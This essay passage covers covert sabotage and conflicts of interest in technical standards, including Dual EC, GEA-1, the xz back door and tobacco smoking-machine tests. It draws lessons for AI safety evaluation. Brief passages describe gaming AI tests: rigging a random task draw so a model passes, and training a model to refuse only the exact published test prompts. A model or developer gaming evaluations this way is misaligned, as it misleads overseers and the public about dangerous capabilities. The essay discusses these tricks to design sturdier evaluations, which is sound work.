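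The payment to RSA Security is the most disputed part of the case. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE. RSA denied making a secret contract to put a generator it knew was flawed into its products, but it did not directly deny taking money. Both accounts could be true if RSA accepted a government contract without knowing about the back door. Its customers would still have had good reason to want to know about the payment, which by Reuters' account was an undisclosed interest.

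Experts who reviewed the case for NIST in 2014 disagreed about how much this proves. Ronald Rivest of MIT, who co-invented a widely used encryption method, thought Dual EC almost certainly contained an NSA back door. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw "no clear signs" that NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined it. Rivest's view fits the evidence better, since Lipner's would require the secrecy about $Q$, the certification rule and the leaked programme to be unrelated.

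### Why checking people did not help

The person behind the 2024 back door in the xz compression software used a false identity, but the NSA took part under its own name. Its employees would have passed any check of identity or employment. They presumably held high security clearances, but clearance tests whether someone can be trusted with the government's secrets. If the agency ordered the back door, employees who helped insert it were being loyal to their employer.

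The conflict of interest was also public. NIST and the X9 members knew that the NSA intercepted communications. Kostyuk and Landau write that the law required NIST to consult the NSA, and that NSA members of a joint working group had overridden their NIST colleagues on other encryption standards in the 1990s. But outsiders did not know that this particular algorithm came from the agency. A reviewer in 2006 might have looked harder at the two unexplained points if the proposal had carried the NSA's name.

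NIST had little capacity to check the work itself because it had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In one draft, Kelsey noted where his expertise ended and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys". The people best qualified to find a weakness therefore worked for the NSA, which had the most reason to insert one.

Excluding the NSA would also have had drawbacks. In the 1970s it helped NIST's predecessor with the Data Encryption Standard, an early encryption method for government and business. It weakened the method by pushing for a shorter key. But it also changed the internal tables, and cryptographers learned years later that the new tables protected against an attack they had not known about at the time. Because the NSA had both strengthened and weakened the same standard, judging whether it was trustworthy could not have replaced checking each change.

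### The outside review and the reforms

In 2014 NIST's director asked the agency's advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes individual reports by seven outside experts. The committee found several weaknesses in NIST's procedures. It recommended open competitions where possible, more expert staff, and a review of the requirement to work with the NSA. It said NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it.

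NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought Dual EC had a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The answer to the first question depends on how much one trusts the algorithm's author. Most of the NIST staff trusted the NSA, and no document they had could have proved them wrong. The second question has a definite answer, which any competent mathematician could have given them in 2005.

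The experts' individual proposals went further than the committee's:

- Rivest suggested starting with a team of about 40 cryptographers at NIST, which then had only a handful, and putting all communication with the NSA about standards on the public record.
- Ellen Richey, a risk executive at Visa, wanted NIST to treat the NSA as a participant with a conflict of interest. NIST could disclose which parts came from it, have others review them, and exclude it from final decisions about them.
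- Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, asked for a documented answer to every comment, and suggested that NIST consider accepting anonymous ones.

Richey's proposal amounts to a partial recusal. The NSA could still have contributed its expertise, but it could not have insisted on its own points. Preneel's last suggestion would let someone inside a company or agency report a weakness without risking their job. It carries little danger, because NIST can check a mathematical objection without knowing who made it.

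The review covered NIST's conduct but not the NSA's, and it took only a few months. Rivest and Richey noted that they had not seen the documents NIST was gathering in response to freedom-of-information requests, and Preneel had looked only briefly at some of those already released. Preneel thought NIST had been negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, believed NIST had acted in good faith.

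NIST told the reviewers that it would now credit the NSA for all its contributions to a standard. It finalised its new procedures in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment, and says they incorporate the committee's recommendations.

Bernstein had criticized an early draft of these procedures on the cr.yp.to blog in April 2014, before the review, complaining that NIST did not even acknowledge that its process was open to sabotage. He wanted NIST to publish all its communications with the NSA. Because the NSA could get around this by paying third parties to carry its messages, he also suggested that NIST require financial disclosures from contributors. He disclosed that he had himself received three grants from NIST.

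Kostyuk and Landau reach a milder verdict eight years later, concluding that NIST remains the only viable source of encryption standards that countries around the world will trust. One reason they give is that NIST had earned goodwill through an open competition, begun in 1997, for the Advanced Encryption Standard. Cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's proposals in public, and NIST chose a Belgian design. Landau once served on a NIST advisory board, so she is not a complete outsider either. The two verdicts are compatible, since users can reasonably prefer NIST to every alternative while its process still has gaps.

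### Constants with a verifiable origin

The most useful lesson from Dual EC is Lipner's proposed rule that no standard should contain a constant whose origin nobody can explain. NIST could have picked a public starting number, called a seed, and put it through a one-way function to produce $Q$. Anyone could have repeated the calculation, but nobody, including whoever picked the seed, would have known $d$, because the function gives a point without revealing how it relates to $P$. Felten suggested that NIST could have done this at a public ceremony.

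Others can verify a calculation that starts from a published seed, but this is reassuring only if the person who ran it could not keep trying seeds until they liked the result. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends certain elliptic curves, and the NSA chose the seeds for some of them. Felten points out that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have found a seed that led to a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. There is no evidence that it did this.

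The same problem would arise in an AI evaluation. Consider the invented test described earlier, in which a model fails if it completes 20% or more of 100 dangerous tasks. Suppose the evaluators draw the 100 tasks at random from a pool of 1,000 with the same mix of easy, hard and impossible tasks. The model would complete 29.5% of a typical set, but in roughly one draw in 300 it would complete less than 20% and pass. An evaluator who could secretly try 1,000 random seeds would have about a 95% chance of finding such a draw, and could then publish the seed as proof that the selection was random.

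To prevent this, the evaluators could fix the pool first and publish a digital fingerprint of it, which would expose any later change without revealing the tasks. They could then take the seed from an event that none of them controls, such as a future lottery draw. This would work equally well if one of the evaluators were untraceable. It would not stop someone from filling the pool with impossible tasks, so a trusted reviewer would still have to check the tasks.

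Felten also wanted standards that resist back doors no matter which constants they use. Dual EC could have passed each output through a one-way function before releasing it. In the small example, the attacker would then never see the 17 and so could not cube it.

### Simon and Speck

Dual EC made other countries less willing to accept the NSA's work. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two encryption methods for devices with little computing power, and it later proposed them to ISO. Delegates from several countries objected, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel. Reuters reported in 2017 that some feared the NSA was promoting the methods because it knew how to break them. They also complained that the agency had explained too little about the design. The NSA withdrew the weakest versions, but in 2018 the ISO group decided not to standardise the rest.

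Nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions of either method, so the delegates may have refused two good designs. ISO had alternatives, though, and lost little by refusing. A different ISO group adopted both methods for radio tags.

The delegates could take the NSA's record into account only because they knew the designs were the NSA's. If the agency had sent the proposal through a company, as it had in effect done with Johnson's presentation in 2004, the delegates would have had to judge it on content alone. Knowing who wrote the proposal helped them decide how much to demand from it, but not whether it was weak.

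### GEA-1

GEA-1 protected mobile internet traffic on early GPRS networks. Experts at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, designed it in 1998 and kept it secret. It uses a 64-bit key, so an attacker should have to try up to $2^{64}$ keys.

In 2021 Christof Beierle, Patrick Derbez and colleagues published an analysis of the algorithm, which they had obtained from a source. They found that two of its three internal registers, which together hold 64 bits, could start in only $2^{40}$ combinations. This cut the attacker's work by a factor of about 17 million. The researchers then generated around a million random variants of the design, and none was nearly as weak. They concluded that the weakness was very unlikely to be accidental.

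ETSI said it had followed export rules, which restricted strong encryption at the time. That makes the motive more ordinary, but users still got a 64-bit key with only 40-bit protection, and nobody told them. The case is covert sabotage if the designers meant to hide the weakness, though the whole group may have known about it. Vetting its members would not have helped, since they may have been doing what their governments required.

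The evidence against GEA-1 comes almost entirely from its design. The mathematics involved is not especially advanced, so outsiders could have found the flaw in the 1990s if ETSI had published the algorithm, but secrecy delayed the discovery by more than 20 years.

### The argument over post-quantum encryption

Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption, so NIST has standardised replacements. The main one for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, came out of an open international competition and became a standard in 2024. Bernstein, who had worked on competing designs, sued for records of the NSA's role in the process. In 2023 he accused NIST of overstating the security of ML-KEM's smallest version. NIST rejected his analysis.

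A related dispute broke out in 2025 at the Internet Engineering Task Force over how web connections should use ML-KEM. Most early users combine it with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. A draft before the group would also allow ML-KEM alone, which the NSA prefers for American national security systems. Bernstein argues that the second layer adds very little overhead and would protect users if someone found a flaw in ML-KEM. He attributes the push to drop it to the NSA's buying power, and compares the case to Dual EC.

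Supporters of the draft reply that it adds an option without stopping anyone from using both layers. They consider a single method simpler to build and check, and some vendors need it to sell to the US government. They also point out that academics and company researchers, mostly in Europe, designed ML-KEM in public. The group's chairs adopted the draft as a working document over Bernstein's objections, and he challenged their finding that there was enough agreement to do so.

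Unlike Dual EC, ML-KEM has no fixed pair of points that someone could have chosen, because each key comes with its own public numbers, which a one-way function generates from a fresh random seed. A secret weakness would have to lie in the mathematics, where Russian or Chinese researchers could find it too. The NSA's plan to protect its own secrets with ML-KEM is therefore fairly good evidence that it knows of no such weakness. The agency's use of Dual EC was much less reassuring, because only someone who knew $d$ could exploit that back door.

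None of this rebuts Bernstein's argument for a second layer. New methods sometimes fail, so the argument holds even if the NSA is entirely honest. Bernstein also has an interest, because he designed the curve that the most common combination uses. Both sides' interests are well known, and other members of the group can judge the burden of the extra layer for themselves.

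## Concealed interests and packed votes in industrial standards

The evidence about the NSA's intentions in Dual EC is mostly circumstantial. Lawsuits over boilers, electrical pipes, memory chips and cigarettes have produced more direct evidence of motive, because courts can force people to testify and companies to hand over internal papers. The people in these disputes wanted to sell products, and most worked openly for companies with a stake in the result.

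### The boiler letter

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety codes that many governments copy into law. A boiler that runs dry can explode, so ASME's boiler code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to a certain level. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newer rival, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger the cutoff. In early 1971 a large gas company in Brooklyn switched from M&M to Hydrolevel.

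The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes M&M's response. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M executive sent it.

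ASME's staff secretary passed the letter to Hardin, as he did with all such questions, and Hardin, who had helped to write it, drafted the reply. The rules allowed a chairman to reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial". The secretary signed Hardin's text without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

The reply warned that with a time delay, nobody could be sure the water would stay at a safe level. This was bad reasoning, because a device with a delay of a few seconds could still cut off the fuel in time if it was fitted a little higher. But M&M's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

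Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and complained. James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, reported its view of the complaint to the main committee and suggested a warning paragraph for ASME's answer. The answer conceded that the code allowed time delays, but customers stayed wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. His part in writing it became public in 1975, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

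In a 1973 memo, an M&M executive recommended keeping James on, crediting his "efforts and skill in influencing the various code making bodies" for the company's success. The executive may have exaggerated to protect James's job, but the memo shows that M&M saw his committee work as part of its business strategy.

James concealed his part in writing the question, which a declaration of affiliation would not have revealed. Nobody accused him of hiding his employer. A recusal rule for questions about competitors' products would have kept him out of the later discussion. Any conflict of interest would have been harder to spot in Hardin's case, because he worked for an insurance company. ITT, a conglomerate, controlled the insurer and bought M&M within the year, but in early 1971 his employer's name alone would not have suggested a stake in M&M's sales.

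### Who is liable

Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets, except the lawsuit itself, for salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost before a jury. The judgment was about $7.5 million, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation.

Six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld ASME's liability. Five of them relied on apparent authority, the principle that an organisation is responsible for the acts of people who appear to speak for it, so a standards body can be liable even if its officer acted only for his employer and nobody else in the organisation knew. ASME argued that it should be liable only for conduct it had approved, but the majority replied that such a rule would reward it for knowing as little as possible about what its officers did.

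Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this unfair to volunteer organisations. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and he saw no way for it to protect itself against one dishonest answer. He also pointed out that the original judgment was over nine times what the companies that benefited had paid. The majority's best evidence against him was that ASME had already begun to reduce the risk by publishing every written question and answer, and had corrected a few of the answers as a result. Publication would have let Hydrolevel challenge the reply much sooner, though it would not have revealed who wrote the question.

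The ruling pressures standards bodies to supervise their officers, but it mainly protects competitors. Someone who weakened an AI safety test so that every developer passed would endanger the public without shutting out any company, which might leave no rival with a reason to sue. The majority also did not decide what would happen if someone challenged an interpretation that ASME had made in good faith and on reasonable safety grounds.

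After the case, engineers still saw a place on committees for people with interests. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), describes their participation as ethical and valuable if the committee is balanced and everyone fully discloses their interests and works in good faith towards a fair document.

### Buying a majority

In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association had to decide whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Almost all conduit was then steel. One of the association's expert panels had approved plastic, and a simple majority at the annual meeting could put it into the code.

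Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 judgment in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, they recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied. The recruits included sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The companies paid over $100,000 for memberships and expenses. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, where group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when and how to vote.

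Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164, and it would have won if five fewer recruits had voted.

The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Anyone could join, and every member at the meeting could vote. Limits on the share of votes from one interest might have helped, but only if voters such as the sales director's wife were counted as part of the steel industry.

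The maker of the plastic conduit sued. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a tall building. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process, and it awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law would triple to $11.4 million.

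Allied argued that, because so many states copied the code into law, its conduct had the legal protection that companies have when they lobby governments. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that following an association's rules does not make conduct lawful if the rules fail to prevent members with an economic interest from biasing the result. The two dissenters feared that companies would hesitate to raise real safety concerns about a competitor's product in case a jury doubted their motives.

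Allied's lawyer also told the U.S. Supreme Court that the vote had not settled the matter, because the jury had found that the plastic manufacturer had a full and effective appeal. The 1984 code allowed plastic conduit in buildings of less than three storeys, so the packed vote delayed the product but did not exclude it permanently.

A similar but much more disputed case occurred in Sweden in 2007, when the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) voted on whether Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, should become an ISO standard. *Hijacked OOXML vote* (Krantz) reports that any organisation could join the working group for 17,000 kronor, about $2,500. More than 20 companies joined shortly before the vote. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reports that all the newcomers were Microsoft partners and voted yes, while none of the original members did. *Microsoft accused of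 buying Swedish votes* (The Local, 2007) says only that many had strong links to Microsoft. The format won by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions.

An email then emerged in which Microsoft offered partners "marketing contributions" if they joined and voted. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that Microsoft blamed a single Swedish employee, who had written to two partners. Neowin's *Swedes invalidate OOXML vote over fraud allegations* reports that Microsoft said the messages broke its policy, that it had told both recipients to ignore them, and that its rival IBM had lobbied too. The email is good evidence that two companies were offered an inducement, but it does not establish why the others joined.

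*SIS nixes OOXML approval* (The Register, 2007) reports that SIS annulled the vote only because someone had apparently voted more than once. There was no time for another meeting, so Sweden abstained in the international ballot. This probably still helped Microsoft, since the original members would have voted no. Buying seats for 23 companies would have cost about $57,500 at the normal fee, and SIS did not cite the buying of seats as a reason for the annulment.

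### Silence under a vague rule

Rambus invents computer memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers. It applied for a broad patent in 1990, joined JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, in 1992, and left in 1996. From 1999 it told manufacturers that two JEDEC standards used four of its patented technologies and that they had to pay. By then switching to alternatives would have been expensive, and about 90% of production came to follow those standards.

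The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled in 2006 that Rambus had gained an illegal monopoly by deliberately misleading JEDEC about its patent interests. The FTC also capped what Rambus could charge. A federal appeals court in Washington set aside the ruling and the cap in April 2008. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has published the court's judgment. *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, a commentary on the decision, describes it as one of a long series of conflicting rulings on the company.

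The FTC believed that if Rambus had disclosed its patent interests, JEDEC would either have chosen other technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties, but it could not say which was more likely. The court assumed that preventing JEDEC from choosing other technologies would have harmed competition. But if disclosure would only have led to lower royalties for the same technology, the court held, Rambus had not broken antitrust law, because a company may not be held liable under that law for using deception merely to charge more for a monopoly it would have had anyway. The FTC's case failed because it had not shown that JEDEC would have chosen other technologies.

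The court also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rule. The manual required participants to disclose any patents or "pending patents" they knew of that might be involved in the work. When Rambus attended its last JEDEC meeting, it had no patent that manufacturers needed for any JEDEC standard. Much of what it didn't disclose was its plans to amend its patent applications to cover more of the standard, and the manual did not mention such plans.

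The FTC therefore relied on what members had understood the rule to mean. Five members testified that it covered unfiled amendments, though some of their testimony was ambiguous, and another testified that it did not. Companies normally guard plans for such amendments as trade secrets, so the judges expected a duty to reveal them to competitors to be stated clearly. They reasoned that the vaguer an expectation is, the harder it should be to blame someone for the effects of ignoring it.

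Another appeals court did hold that the chip company Qualcomm had a duty to disclose patents while it helped write a video standard. IPWatchdog (2009) attributes the different results to differences in proof, not to approval of Rambus's alleged conduct. In the Rambus case, it was therefore unclear whether the company had a duty to disclose what it allegedly concealed.

An AI standards body that asked participants for "any relevant interests" would have the same difficulty if it later tried to punish someone. Punishing someone would be easier if it had asked who had paid them for work on AI in the past three years. AEF-1's employment question is clear enough to enforce but too narrow to cover past jobs. A list of precise questions followed by a general duty to disclose would probably work best, with penalties mainly for false answers to the questions.

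### The smoking machine

Of these cases, cigarette testing most closely resembles AI evaluation. A laboratory tests a product under fixed conditions, and regulators set a limit on the resulting number. In the ISO method, a machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute, and the laboratory measures the tar and nicotine in the smoke. The method can rank brands under identical conditions, but it was never designed to measure what smokers inhale. When the FTC adopted its own, very similar method in 1967, it said that method was not designed to measure this either.

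Manufacturers found that they could lower the reading by putting tiny holes in the filter. The holes let in fresh air, which dilutes the smoke. If a puff has volume $V$ and a share $v$ of it is fresh air, the volume that comes through the burning tobacco is

$$V(1-v).$$

Suppose a cigarette has holes that let in fresh air, which makes up 80% of each puff the machine takes. With a 35-millilitre puff, the machine draws $35\times 0.2=7$ millilitres through the tobacco. A smoker takes a 50-millilitre puff and covers some of the holes with her lips and fingers, so fresh air makes up only 40% of it. She draws $50\times 0.6=30$ millilitres through the tobacco, more than four times as much. (The smoker's figures and the 80% are invented, and real smoke does not dilute quite so simply.) Smokers who get too little nicotine also puff more often, which widens the gap.

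British American Tobacco (BAT) took this furthest with its Barclay brand. The filter had four air channels along the outside, which a smoker's lips inevitably squeezed. BAT sold Barclay as an "ultra-light" cigarette with 1 milligram of tar, but it produced 5 milligrams when the channels were blocked. An AI developer could get a similar effect by training a model to refuse the exact prompts in a published test while still answering slightly different ones.

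Much of the evidence about the companies' conduct comes from their own files. *Working the System*, a study of BAT's lobbying in the EU, explains that American lawsuits forced the leading companies to make internal documents public. The files show that the industry did most of the scientific work behind the ISO method. CORESTA, an industry research organisation, developed and tested the methods, and ISO's tobacco committee then turned them into standards, usually with few changes.

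In a letter from the early 1990s, a Philip Morris employee described CORESTA as fully controlled by the industry and the ISO committee as about 80% industry. He advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. His estimate fits the attendance at a 1995 meeting of the committee, where only nine of the 52 people present identified themselves as coming from a national standards body or the committee's secretariat, though he may have been boasting. The chairman had worked for Imperial Tobacco and was credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

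Outsiders could take part, but CORESTA tried to limit their influence. Its 1996 minutes describe government laboratories as "eager to have their say" at ISO. They also record a proposal to invite such laboratories to help validate a new test of hand-rolled cigarettes once CORESTA had settled the method. By then the laboratories could check that they all got the same result, but it would be late to ask whether the test measured the right thing. Health organisations had mostly not tried to join, so the industry faced little opposition anyway.

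Rivalry between the companies was only a limited check on the standard. Philip Morris protested that the standard machine gave a false reading for Barclay, and the two argued about it at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China. BAT replied that all ventilated cigarettes gave smokers more than the machine measured and that Barclay's larger gap was no reason to treat it differently. In 1989 the companies agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for cigarettes with channels and that the measurement of ordinary ventilated cigarettes would stay the same. Philip Morris also agreed to drop its litigation over Barclay.

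So each company had a reason to expose a trick that only its rival used, but neither wanted to expose the one they shared. A committee of competing AI developers might likewise notice a test that favoured one of them, but accept one that every model passed too easily.

The clearest case of a changed test involves a 1990 European directive that limited cigarettes to 15 milligrams of tar. Philip Morris had anticipated the limit by 1988 and assembled a team from 23 national markets to harmonise the different testing methods. According to a 1993 company memo, the new ISO method lowered readings by about 1 milligram at the 15-milligram level. Marlboro's reading fell from about 15.5 milligrams, which was over the limit, to about 14.5. The memo stressed that "no product change ever took place".

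This is a real example of the problem in the invented AI test, where a model passes because the evaluator cuts the number of attempts. The change was also easy to defend, because national methods differed in details such as how much of the cigarette the machine smoked, which changed tar readings by around 10%, and there were good reasons to want a single method. Laboratories compared results extensively before ISO adopted the method in 1991. The reduction for Marlboro was about 6%, well within the existing differences. A reviewer who saw only the proposal would have had no particular reason to object, and the motive appears only in the company's files.

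These files strongly suggest that companies knew the smoking machine's readings misrepresented what smokers inhaled, designed cigarettes to exploit this, and worked to keep the method in place. They do not prove that anyone designed the machine to mislead, since its basic method is older than many of those cigarettes. The 1991 change comes closest to covert sabotage, because Philip Morris had a hidden aim when it helped change a test that regulators relied on. But the memo describes one company's strategy, and other participants may simply have wanted consistent measurements.

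Disclosing employers would have achieved little on the ISO committee, where most people already knew that the industry dominated, but it might have mattered more elsewhere. In 1993 a consultant working for CORESTA on pesticide residues served as a temporary adviser to a meeting of two UN agencies on the same subject. He had previously been secretary of the agencies' joint working group, and CORESTA boasted in its papers that he could get even classified files from the World Health Organization (WHO). Asking him about his current clients would have revealed the conflict if he had answered honestly.

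Canada responded to the test's failure by adding a second, more intense smoking test, so manufacturers had to report a range of figures. The range gives consumers better information, though no machine setting can reproduce how every smoker smokes. A WHO-sponsored meeting in 2000 recommended removing the tar and nicotine figures from cigarette packets because they misled people about the risks.

In 2006 an American judge ruled that the major cigarette companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise", according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. The WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. This requirement goes much further than disclosure or balance because it treats an entire industry as having a conflict of interest. It would be harder to apply to AI because developers employ many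 of the people who understand the systems, but governments could still require someone with no stake in the result to choose the test conditions.

ISO's tobacco committee still exists. It now has a subcommittee for vaping products, which has published six standards, according to ISO.

### The cases that reach a court

Each of these disputes became public because someone had the power or the money to pursue it. James had to testify before the Senate, Allied's competitor could afford years of litigation, and large lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to open their archives. Without the records from these proceedings, the boiler letter would look like a cautious safety opinion and the new smoking method like routine harmonisation.

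The same conditions make the cases a poor sample. A standards dispute is more likely to reach court if it costs an identifiable company a lot of money, and more likely to reveal internal memos if it happens in the United States, where each side can demand the other's documents. A weakened safety test might harm many people slightly, or nobody until an accident years later. The person responsible may have written nothing down, particularly if they acted alone.

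Court records are therefore not enough to estimate how common such conduct is. Five known cases would imply about 50 in total if one serious case in ten comes to light, or about 500 if only one in a hundred does, and the records contain no evidence for choosing between these figures. The records also don't show how many people with similar interests behaved honestly, so a standards body cannot use them to judge how suspicious to be of the next company employee who proposes a cheaper test.

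## False and untraceable identities in open-source projects

Open-source projects leave a better record than the companies in those lawsuits did, because most of their discussions and changes are public. Outsiders can often use that record to reconstruct, without going to court, how someone abused a project's trust. Anyone can read the code and submit a change, called a patch, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. Open-source software is also the largest setting in which strangers with unverified names gain authority over shared technical work.

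### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and Linux systems use it widely. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and was still looking after the project, unpaid, in 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from the public archives.

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small, harmless patch. More good patches followed, and Collin first accepted one in February 2022. In April someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness and said that Tan, who had been helping him privately, might get a bigger role.

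The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote in June that the project would not progress until it had a new maintainer, because the current one had lost interest. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but told Collin to know his limits and hand over part of the work. A day later Kumar publicly asked Tan why Tan couldn't commit the changes directly. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

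Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, extra identities that Tan or an accomplice ran to imitate independent support. The evidence is circumstantial. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data, and Kumar and Ens did not write to the list again. Collin had little reason to suspect their emails, because real users also send rude, impatient emails to volunteers.

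Collin handed over control gradually.

| Date | What Tan gained |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Bug reports, shared with Collin |
| December 2022 | Direct changes to the code, without Collin's approval |
| March 2023 | Publication of new versions, and reports from an automated bug-finding service |
| January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

Tan needed 14 months of useful work to get direct access to the code. Another 14 months later, in February 2024, Tan published a version with a back door that let the attacker run commands on certain Linux computers without logging in. Collin seems to have suspected nothing. On 20 March he proposed listing Tan as a fellow maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

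### Discovery and attribution

The back door would be useful only once Linux distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, included the new version. Tan emailed a Fedora developer asking him to include it. In late March someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had contributed to xz once before, asked Debian to update, and emails from more unknown addresses supported the request. By then the back door had reached test versions of both distributions.

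Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor in xz without setting out to check the project or its maintainers. Over several weeks, he had noticed that logins on a test version of Debian used a lot of processing power and that a tool for finding memory faults reported errors. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he first suspected a problem with Debian's copy, but then traced it to the xz project itself. He warned Debian privately on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version the same day. He told the public on 29 March, about five weeks after the first compromised version came out.

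The attacker may have been rushing, and with more time might have fixed the faults that Freund noticed. Another project was about to remove the connection to xz that the attack relied on, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker sped up as a result.

This was sabotage beyond reasonable doubt, because a back door that obeys one attacker's hidden commands does not get into a program by accident. It's unclear who was responsible. LWN, a news site about Linux, called Jia Tan "a probable alias for person or persons unknown". In 2026 LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* still described the attacker only as "most likely a state actor" and cited no evidence. The group belongs to the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. Because the group is developing an identity system, it has some interest in making the threat sound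 frightening. An intelligence agency would have the patience for a two-year operation, but a small criminal group or one determined person could also write occasional patches for that long.

Most of Tan's changes carried a time zone that includes China, but a few appeared to come from further west. Colomar (2024) checked those few and concluded that they were "a red herring", and that Tan's own activity had consistently used the first time zone. Even a consistent time zone is weak evidence of where Tan was, because anyone can change the setting on a computer. Tan therefore remained untraceable and used a false name, whereas the suspected saboteur in the Dual EC case was a known agency whose intent was disputed.

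### The University of Minnesota's test

Before Jia Tan sent the first patch to xz, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota had deceived the Linux kernel's maintainers in a study the maintainers had not consented to join. The researchers submitted patches with deliberate flaws to see whether reviewers would catch them, and wrote a paper about these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

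In April 2021 the maintainers received patches that seemed to them to continue the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable versions, asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university and to recheck all its past ones, according to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the ban covered the entire university system. The Linux Foundation demanded details of everything the researchers had submitted and wanted the university's future ethics reviews to ensure that people consent to experiments on them. The researchers apologised on 24 April, but Kroah-Hartman replied that there was nothing to discuss until the university had met the demands.

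The Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers, organised the re-review. The university had sent nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Two days into the work, the board thought the vast majority were in good faith, according to its statement in Corbet (2021), *A statement on the UMN mess*. It published its report on 5 May. The reviewers had found some honest mistakes, but none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Confirming this took a lot of reviewers' time. If each of 400 patches took half an hour to recheck (an invented figure), the work would have taken 200 hours.

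Sorting people by employer caused errors in both directions. One kernel notice described commits from the university's email addresses as submitted in "bad faith", which was unfair to colleagues who had sent real fixes. Board member Kees Cook agreed in an email exchange with Pavel Machek that the wording should have separated malicious changes from valid ones. The re-review also missed a private Gmail account. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that a visiting student on the team had sent four patches from it.

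The researchers really did work at a university, so a check of their employment would have found nothing wrong. But because they could be traced, unlike Jia Tan, the kernel community was able to complain to their department. Within three weeks it had an apology, an account of what they had submitted and a meeting with the university.

### Which names projects accept

*On "real name" policies* (DeVault, 2023) finds that projects usually justify real-name rules with copyright, and most of these rules were not designed to catch saboteurs. Each contributor to the Linux kernel signs off a patch to certify that they have the right to submit it, and that promise is worth little if nobody knows who made it. Kroah-Hartman therefore added a rule in 2006 that contributors must use their real name, with "no pseudonyms or anonymous contributions". He later wrote, in an email sent as Greg KH to someone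 who asked about privacy, that if people wouldn't put their name on their code, something must be wrong with it.

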